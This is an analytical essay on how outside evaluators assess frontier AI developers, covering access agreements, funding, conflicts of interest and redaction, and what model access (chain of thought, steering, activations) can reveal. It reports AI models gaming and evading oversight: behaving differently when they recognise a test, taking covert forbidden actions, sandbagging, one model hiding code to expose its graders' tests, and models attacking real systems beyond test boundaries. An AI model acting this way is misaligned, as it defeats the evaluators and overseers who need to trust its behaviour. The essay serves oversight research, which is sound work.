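OpenAI also tried to influence the agenda of the whole field. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. A developer's suggestions are useful because its staff know where their own doubts lie, but they may overlook dangers an outsider would notice.

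Readers of any report should check who wrote the questions, who chose the material, and whether the evaluators could follow a lead beyond the original scope. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### Access to systems and people

Anthropic has given METR's six staff company equipment, desks and use of its internal tools. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI offers narrower access, to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible.

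This access does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's, though it has good reason to present that access favourably. Apollo Research argued on 29 September that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee, but accepted less seven weeks later. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

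Critics object most to the limits on contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research's evaluators may talk to employees on a pre-approved list, but must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

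According to Von Arx, none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat system where staff discuss their work. This is a serious loss, because an evaluator who has to ask for each document cannot ask for one they do not know exists. Suppose an engineer switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. The incident might not appear in the formal record, but searching Slack for the monitor's name would find it in seconds.

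The risks of letting evaluators read staff chat justify filters and secure rooms better than they justify a complete ban, since a company could let evaluators search the relevant teams' channels under supervision. Staff chat contains customers' information, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI can reduce this kind of risk by having evaluators work on its own premises and devices.

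OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The first claim is true if a standard means something the whole industry accepts, but the forum's conditions had been public for two months, and Transluce is using AEF-1 in this programme. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and readers will be able to compare the terms of the two to see whether access has deepened.

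### Choosing the evaluators

The developer chooses the evaluator, and may prefer the most lenient if several are available. The forum proposes admitting more than one. Both companies have done so, but disagreement between evaluators is useful to the public only if they examine overlapping questions and can publish their differences. OpenAI has given each organisation a different focus, so the evaluators will seldom be able to contradict one another.

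The developer may also be able to reject individual evaluators. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper grounds for refusal, because a company should check people before giving them access to its systems, but it could also use them to exclude a persistent critic. An outsider should check whether the agreement limits the grounds for refusal to a fixed list and whether the number of refusals is published. Transluce has promised to publish refusals of access, and could do the same for refusals of staff.

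### Who pays

Developers can most easily afford to pay for outside evaluations, and they benefit from a credible report. But an evaluator that wants another contract has reason not to upset its client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The forum bars payments that depend on the findings, but an ordinary fee can have the same effect if the evaluator expects to lose the next contract if its findings are unfavorable.

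Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Such benefits can also create dependence. METR acknowledges that developers have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use, and that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that withdrew them after a harsh report would set back METR's work, even if it had never paid METR a fee. It therefore matters what an evaluator receives in kind, and how much of its work would stop without it.

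Evaluators that refuse fees usually depend on donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to survive losing any single developer's goodwill. But a few donors may provide most of the money, share the same beliefs about AI, or own shares in a company under evaluation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

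Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities has its own money at stake, so it wants to know the true risk. However, it can lose no more than the amount it has insured, so it has little reason to study a catastrophe many times larger. It may also keep its findings private because they help it set prices.

Under a levy, every developer would pay into a common fund and a separate body would hire the evaluators. The body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies has long drawn its budget from fees on those companies. With a levy, payments are no longer tied to individual reports, and developers can also be prevented from choosing their own evaluators. But somebody has to compel companies to pay, and so few companies build frontier models that the fund could be at risk if even one threatened to withdraw.

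A government can pay for evaluators from taxes, as Britain does for the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluators then do not need the developers' money, but they still need the support of ministers, who can cut their budget or discourage findings that would embarrass a favoured national industry. A good test of all five models is the forum's fourth condition, that the evaluator would still have its funding a year after publishing something the payer hated.

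### Conflicts of interest

Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The forum's standard is stricter, and its first condition rules out other significant business with the developer. By that standard Accenture, a consultancy, is an awkward choice, because it and Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025. Enron's auditor had a similar conflict, earning more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Anthropic gives Accenture fewer rights than it gives METR, but a favourable report from a business partner should still carry less weight.

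Evaluators can also find themselves judging their own work. Apollo Research previously helped OpenAI test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion. Its experience makes it better at the job, but a finding that the methods had failed might reflect badly on its earlier work. Goodfire may have a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to please a client that may one day buy it.

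Personal ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw. By that standard, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

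The comparison with accountants is fair, but following it strictly would have a drawback. Few people understand how companies train frontier models, and most of them know each other, so a team with no ties to the industry might miss a misleading test that an experienced researcher would recognise at once. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

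A workable compromise is for evaluators to disclose their ties by name to someone who can act on them, and to keep people with close relationships off the relevant team. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required waits before moving between evaluator and developer. An outsider should check how long the wait is and whether it applies in both directions, since the hope of a well-paid job can influence an evaluator as much as an old friendship.

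### Duration and disputes

A short assessment can work if its target is narrow. In three weeks, a METR employee working with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A few weeks is much less adequate for checking a claim that a model never misbehaves in internal use, because evaluators must first learn how the company's systems work and then search months of records. A known end date also lets a company postpone a risky project until the evaluators have gone.

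The prospect of renewal also puts pressure on Transluce. It will write its first report before the details of the larger 2027 assessment are settled, so OpenAI will know how harsh the report is when it decides how much access to grant next time. Transluce can be aware of this without any threat from OpenAI. A contract that fixed the terms of both assessments in advance would remove most of the pressure.

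Anthropic's arrangement with METR is meant to continue, and the company compares the evaluators to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. This objection is stronger than the one about friendships, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whose authority comes from the law, whereas METR is protected only by an agreement and the embarrassment Anthropic would suffer by ending it. That embarrassment is some deterrent, especially after such a public pledge, but it would be weakest in a crisis, when the company might have more to lose from the evaluators' findings than from expelling them. Outsiders should look for a minimum term, a list of grounds for ending the agreement early, and a right for the evaluator to publish what it had found by then.

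Transluce has the clearest published procedure for disputes. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a group within the OpenAI Foundation's board that is meant to provide independent oversight. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This access to the committee meets the forum's condition that evaluators be able to reach the board.

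The procedure still leaves the final decision with OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it. An outside arbitrator would be better, though the arbitrator would need clearance to see the disputed material. Without one, the evaluator's best protection is the right to announce that a dispute took place and how it ended. Any agreement that makes the existence of a dispute confidential deserves suspicion.

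### Redaction and publication

Every agreement here lets the developer keep some information out of the public report, sometimes for good reason. The grounds for withholding information, who makes the final decision, and what the evaluator can say about the missing material are the terms that matter.

Apollo Research's terms are good on the first and third of these points. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. The terms call these "requests", a word Transluce also uses about its own reports, so it is somewhat unclear whether the evaluator can refuse. If it cannot, the developer can veto individual passages.

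METR's agreement with Anthropic shows why the exact terms on redaction matter. Anthropic cannot block a report, and it has described the redactions it can require as narrow. But according to the note METR attached to its November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so redactions under such a right are narrow only if the company chooses to limit them. Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

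That is a legitimate ground under the forum's conditions, which allow protection of intellectual property. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Contracts could reduce the damage by making redactions expire, since details of a training method that are valuable today may be common knowledge in a year.

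Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Describing this restriction carefully does not fix it. Readers will learn nothing about these models from a report that contains no alarming results, and any serious findings about them will reach the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. This falls short of the forum's third condition, and it affects the models that the public has the fewest other ways to examine.

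Developers also want time to fix what assessors find before it is published, and one of OpenAI's September principles gives them that time. Delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole that others could exploit, and researchers who find holes in ordinary software often give the manufacturer 90 days. There is much less reason to delay a finding that staff ignored warnings. An agreement should therefore limit delay to findings that could help an attacker, and set a maximum number of days. Without a deadline, a company could postpone a damaging report until after a product launch and still truthfully say it had never blocked publication.

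### Employees as a source of evidence

Some of what evaluators need to know exists only in employees' memories. An engineer may know that colleagues ignore a certain alert, or that a test in the official report was the fourth attempt after three bad results. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Testimony can mislead, since people forget, hold grudges and see only their own part of the company. An evaluator should therefore look for records that confirm it.

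METR used interviews as well as written answers in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, and tried to indicate where this non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Written answers are precise, but lawyers and managers can edit them. In an interview, evaluators can ask follow-up questions and notice hesitation. Interviews are most useful when the evaluators choose whom to interview, no manager is present, and junior staff take part as well as the people who wrote the safety report.

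In OpenAI's pilots, Apollo Research cannot publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that one group of AI agents runs without monitoring. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or check whether those agents are missing from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo could not access the records, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

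The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a casual remark may be wrong and the company should have a chance to correct it. But it also gives the company some control over evidence against it. A better rule would let evaluators publish an unconfirmed statement, labelled as such, with the company's reply beside it, as newspapers usually do.

The approved list creates a more serious problem for employees with concerns. If an employee is not on the list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter properly, so the employee cannot count on speaking in confidence and may decide not to start the conversation. The forum's fifth condition, which calls for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, is meant to prevent this.

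In 2026 OpenAI dismissed researchers over alleged sharing of information with METR, which gave its employees a reason to be careful. The company alleges a breach of confidence. A developer that lets outsiders see secrets under agreed security rules has a real interest in stopping staff from passing them on by other routes, even to an evaluator it trusts. If each employee could decide alone what to share, the company could not promise customers or investors that any of its information was secure.

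Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the dismissals as proof that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not neutral in the dispute. His argument still has force, because voluntary oversight depends on employees who are willing to tell evaluators when the official account is wrong, and dismissals can silence many people besides those who lose their jobs.

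Judging between these positions requires knowing what the researchers shared, whether METR already had permission to see it, and whether the researchers had first raised their concerns inside the company. Sharing a training method that had no bearing on safety would be hard to defend. Telling METR that the information the company had agreed to provide was false or incomplete would be much easier to defend, because the company would then be punishing someone for making the evaluation accurate.

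Whistleblower laws, which bar employers from punishing certain reports, mostly cover reports made to public authorities or within the company, so they usually don't protect an employee who talks to a private evaluator. The developer could provide some of that protection by agreeing in the contract that any employee may tell embedded evaluators, in confidence, anything relevant to the agreed scope, and that it will not discipline or sue employees for doing so. It could also tell all its staff about this promise and give them a private way to contact the evaluators. If the evaluators then reported that nobody had come forward with concerns, that would be at least some evidence that few employees had any.

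## Choosing how much access to the model a test needs

Employees can tell evaluators how a company behaves, but most claims about what a model can or would do require tests of the model itself. How much access a test needs depends on the claim. Evaluators can check refusals with a customer account, but they need more access to check whether the model behaves equally well when it does not detect that it is being tested. Each further kind of access lets evaluators answer another question but also adds to the developer's risk, so they should ask for the least access that would let them disprove the claim if it were false.

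### The public interface

With black-box access, evaluators can show that a model does something harmful by finding one reproducible example, but failing to find one proves much less. The best-known early case against relying on black-box tests is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, to which Apollo Research contributed. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise its objections in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misjudge why the model gave an answer, because they know little about its design.

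This access carries some risk for the developer, because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers and anyone can look for ways around the safeguards. But paying customers can already do both, so an evaluator adds little to that risk.

Evaluation awareness adds another objection. Suppose a test gives a model the chance to disable a monitor, and the model leaves it alone. The model might do the same in real use, or it might have recognised the test. Repeating the test won't show which, because the model may recognise it every time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

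### The raw chain of thought

Evaluators who can read the raw chain of thought can see whether a model wrote that it was being tested, and often whether a harmful act was deliberate or a mistake. By sharing it, the developer risks giving competitors reasoning they can use to train their own models.

Apollo Research had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The rate was 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Testers who could not see the chain of thought would have found the same low rates reassuring.

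If evaluators can also edit the chain of thought, they can test whether this awareness changes what the model does. Apollo and OpenAI did so with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning forbidden or unwanted acts that it concealed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
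|---|---|---|
| Remove reasoning about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert reasoning about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is evidence that the awareness affected o3's behaviour. The starting rates differ, probably because researchers can remove reasoning that mentions a test only from runs that contain it. If so, o3 behaved about as badly after the removal as in runs where it had never mentioned a test.

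Other models may react differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports small effects at most in a similar experiment on models with public weights. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect for each model, which they cannot do if the developer lets them read the reasoning but not edit it.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. The newer model, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who only read the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Asking afterwards is not conclusive either,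 because the question may make the model suspect a test when it had not before.

### Output probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Evaluators can use these probabilities to see how likely a different answer was, which matters when the harmful answer is rare.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An evaluator who could afford only 100 runs would probably have seen nothing wrong, since the chance of no falsification in 100 runs is

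(1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

When a harmful choice depends on a single token, evaluators can read its probability directly, even if it is very small. This is harder for a long task, because the model makes many choices and its reasoning differs from run to run. A low probability also applies only to the exact prompt tested, and a differently worded request could produce a much higher one.

Sharing probabilities is risky for the developer because they contain more information than the text alone, which makes the model easier to copy. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model. The developer could reduce this risk by sharing probabilities only for agreed prompts.

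### Versions with fewer safeguards

When a model refuses to help design a weapon, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have helped. Developers can address this by giving evaluators a version without some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that outside evaluators may test a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. Evaluators can use the version without this training to learn how much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, and the ordinary version to learn how hard it would be to get past them.

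A low score on the unrestricted version is still ambiguous. The evaluators may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The developer has to trust outsiders with a more dangerous model, and in 2026 some of them failed to contain one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity at two outside testing partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for leading developers, had left its test environment connected to the internet. In one scenario it had also invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address, Semafor reported. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some models then took offensive action against real systems. The tests required lowered safeguards but not internet access, which, according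 to Semafor's source, Irregular has since cut off for the models it tests.

### Permission to fine-tune

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. If a little fine-tuning raises a failing score on a dangerous task to a high one, the ability was easy to bring out, and the model may have deliberately underperformed on the first test. Evaluators can also measure how much training it takes to remove the model's refusals. This measurement matters most if thieves might obtain the weights, because they could remove the refusals the same way.

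If fine-tuning doesn't bring out a capability, the evaluators may have chosen the wrong examples or trained for too short a time, and a well-funded attacker might still bring it out.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. The developer can contain much of this risk by training a separate copy on its own machines and deleting it afterwards. The evaluators supply the training examples and see the results but never hold the weights.

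### Activations

Activations are the most direct place to look for a model's unstated awareness that it is being evaluated. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, using automated audits with invented scenarios. It discarded conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, then applied an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, at the point just before each of the model's replies. A typical description was "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

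Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research reports voiced awareness in 0.8% of all turns and unvoiced awareness in 6.5%. The remaining 0.3 percentage points are probably turns that showed both. Someone reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with awareness.

When Anthropic applied the tool to about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, it found unvoiced awareness by the model that it was being tested in only seven, or roughly 0.3%, so the tool was not finding tests everywhere. But Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A simpler method, which compared activations on prompts that did and did not mention a test, gave noisy results that agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

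Later Claude models show similar signs. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always voice it. In September, Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator examine Mythos 5.1 conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested without saying so, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to believe the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

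Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. UK AISI faced this problem when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI did not yet know how much this influenced the attacks and was running further experiments.

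The best evidence on whether these methods can be trusted comes from an experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in November. Such methods are hard to check because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten simple probes, 22 readings from a second method, and a third method in which another model answers questions about the activations. None did consistently better than chance.

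This doesn't overturn Anthropic's result, because the experiment used a much smaller model and did not include Anthropic's verbalizer. The § also tracked exam-style questions much better than safety tests, appearing in 99.7% of answers to one set of general-knowledge questions but only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests. Still, the researchers had meant to make detection easy, so evaluators who find no awareness in a model's activations should not yet conclude that there was none.

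Developers worry that a model's internals reveal its design, and anyone who can read all the weights can steal them. But evaluators rarely need all the weights to look for awareness. The developer can run the evaluators' analysis on its own servers and return only the results.

### Steering internal states

Steering means altering activations while the model runs. Researchers record activations on prompts in which an AI agent recognises a test and on similar prompts in which it does not. They subtract one set from the other to get a pattern associated with recognition, then suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse.

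Anthropic suppressed patterns in an early version of Mythos Preview for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, it also suppressed patterns unrelated to alignment. Suppressing the first set made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with those patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did with nothing suppressed.

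Testing a model while suppressing its awareness of being tested gives better evidence of good behaviour than an ordinary test, but it leaves some doubt. Anthropic used roughly the strongest suppression that did not garble the model's answers, so some awareness may have remained. The patterns it suppressed may also not have included everything the model uses to recognise a test.

Someone could also use the technique for suppressing test awareness to suppress a model's tendency to refuse. Apollo Research therefore asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let evaluators suppress test awareness using what a developer has already built for its own tests. The developer could offer this as a switch, without revealing the patterns behind it or allowing other changes.

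### What deep access could not settle about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version without its guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. Few outside evaluators get this much access, but METR still could not produce a firm measurement.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark it. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

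| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

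METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, or instructions that discouraged cheating, since it thought prompt wording could affect how often models cheat. More access to the model would not obviously have helped. Evaluators should therefore check that their test can produce a usable result before they use their bargaining power to get deeper access.

METR found the open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR said that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not include.

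### The same access as the developer's own testers

Under access parity, outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers used. Apollo Research would allow an exception only if the developer can show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The main argument for parity is that outsiders cannot properly check a result they cannot reproduce. If a company reports that its model behaves well when steered, an evaluator who cannot steer the model has to take the company's word for it.

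Access varies even between evaluators of the same model. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, but Apollo could not. As a result, when Apollo later tested Astra, it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Outside testers may also need access to the same data as the developer. OpenAI tested Astra by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, with another model simulating the tools. This made the test more realistic, although Astra still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% when the tasks were first carried out. An outside tester with full access to the model but no access to the records of those tasks could not have built the same test.

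Under a parity rule, a developer that never examines its model's activations would owe outsiders no access to them, and might even avoid a useful test so that it doesn't have to share it. Regulators or contracts would therefore also need to set a minimum level of access. Apollo suggests including the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this list, but its experience with Astra supports including at least the raw chain of thought.

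Time matters too. An internal team may work with a model for months, and Apollo had three days.

### Earlier checkpoints

Testing only the final checkpoint misses any harm done during internal use and can hide how the model's behaviour developed. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its own chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also tracked how often the model adapted its behaviour to being graded or monitored, and warned that the model's reasoning about grading or monitoring might not stay visible in its chain of thought. An early checkpoint may therefore show reasoning that a later one conceals. If the reasoning disappears but the behaviour stays the same, evaluators have reason to suspect concealment.

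The final model still needs its own tests. Anthropic ran its steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview and did most of its analysis of Mythos 5.1's activations on an early snapshot. Training continued afterwards, so the results may not hold for the models that customers received.

Nobody could test every checkpoint thoroughly. UK AISI has suggested testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when a developer adds tools or other significant features after release, and when outside research makes new abilities accessible. Evaluators should also test a model when its developer starts using it internally. This testing could reveal how developers train their models, but Apollo Research argues that an outsider could review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. An evaluator who did this for several companies would also learn what scheming looks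 like as it emerges, which staff at one developer might never see.

### Making deep access secure

Developers can give deep access without handing over a copy of the model. In the simplest arrangement, evaluators use the developer's computers on its premises, as METR does at Anthropic. The weights stay where they are and the developer can log what the evaluators do, though it may then learn what they are looking for.

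Evaluators can also connect remotely to an isolated environment, where they run their own analysis but can take out only approved results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to such evaluations and the technical safeguards against them. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that prevent export, hardware that shields data from the rest of the machine, and passwords that expire automatically. The power to approve results needs the same contractual limits as the power to redact a report.

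In a third arrangement, the developer runs the test on the evaluator's instructions and sends back the results. This exposes the least of the developer's information. It suits a well-defined test, such as a fixed set of questions, but works badly for an investigation in which the evaluator chooses each question based on the previous result. The evaluator also has to reveal the test and trust that the developer ran it on the right model, though cryptographic checks may eventually help confirm this. Bucknall and colleagues call the problem of protecting both sides' secrets at once "mutual privacy".

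None of these arrangements is safe if the model can escape. The test environment needs to keep the model off the internet as well as protect its weights from theft.

### How likely evaluators are to leak

Hurel and colleagues, writing for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, rated how much each kind of access adds to dangers such as theft and tampering. The taskforce consulted 39 experts and had Google's support. They found that even black-box access carries some risk, and that stolen passwords and accounts left open make every kind of access more dangerous. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of leaks, and most of the incidents they describe did not involve evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason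 not to hand out copies of a model, but a weak reason to keep evaluators from working on the developer's machines.

METR's (2026) account of its two security incidents gives a better idea of the everyday risks. In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that an AI had largely written. A fault in the app turned off the login check without warning. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key to a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which METR had received for free. METR was slow to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and had no spending limit on the key.

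The researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR keeps unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and companies' secrets behind stricter barriers, which held. The second incident, in May, was more worrying. While attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly put some sensitive model outputs in it. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it.

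METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones, and added alerts for unusual key use. Its account suggests that the most likely leak from an evaluator is a key or some transcripts, exposed through carelessness. A developer can cancel a stolen key in minutes but can never recall stolen weights. The fear of leaks therefore justifies keeping the weights on the developer's own machines, but not refusing to let evaluators study activations or steer the model there.

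## Assessing a company from the inside and publishing the result

Even an evaluator with unlimited access to a model can't assess much of the risk from the model alone, because the damage it can do depends on how its developer uses it. Suppose Company A and Company B own identical models. Company A uses its model to answer customers' questions. Company B runs thousands of copies that write code for its next model, start training runs and edit their own monitoring software. A model inclined to misbehave could do far more damage at Company B, but a test of the model would give the same result at both. To tell the companies apart, an evaluator has to find out which unreleased models the staff use, which systems those models can reach, what the company monitors, and what it does after an alert.

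A test before public release may also come too late, and a company may never release some of the models its staff use every day. METR therefore planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and to combine the results into public reports on whether the industry risks losing control of its models (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025).

### From questionnaire to public report

An assessment of a company usually goes through seven steps.

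| Step | What the evaluators learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How the company says it uses, restricts and monitors its models | Staff answer narrowly, or the evaluators forget to ask about something |
| Document review | What the company decided and wrote down at the time | The company picks the documents, and some decisions leave no record |
| Staff interviews | How people really work | People misremember, or avoid criticising their employer |
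| Tests on internal models | What unreleased models can do and tend to do | A model recognises the test |
| Private report | Which findings the company disputes | The evaluators soften findings to stay on good terms |
| Review for redaction | Which facts the company wants to withhold | The company removes embarrassing facts along with secret ones |
| Public report | Whether outsiders can find mistakes | Readers get a verdict without the evidence for it |

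Evaluators learn most by checking the steps against one another. Suppose a company says in the questionnaire that it monitors every internal agent, but an engineer mentions in an interview that her team's agents run on a separate set of machines. Her remark is unconfirmed, so the evaluators can ask for those machines' records and check whether any monitoring covered them. If they had relied on the questionnaire alone, they would have reported full coverage.

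The private report gives a full account to the people who can fix the problems, and lets the company correct factual errors before anyone else reads them. Evaluators who write the full version first can also see exactly how much the public version leaves out.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR carried out its first assessment across several companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or permitting it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how capable the models were, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

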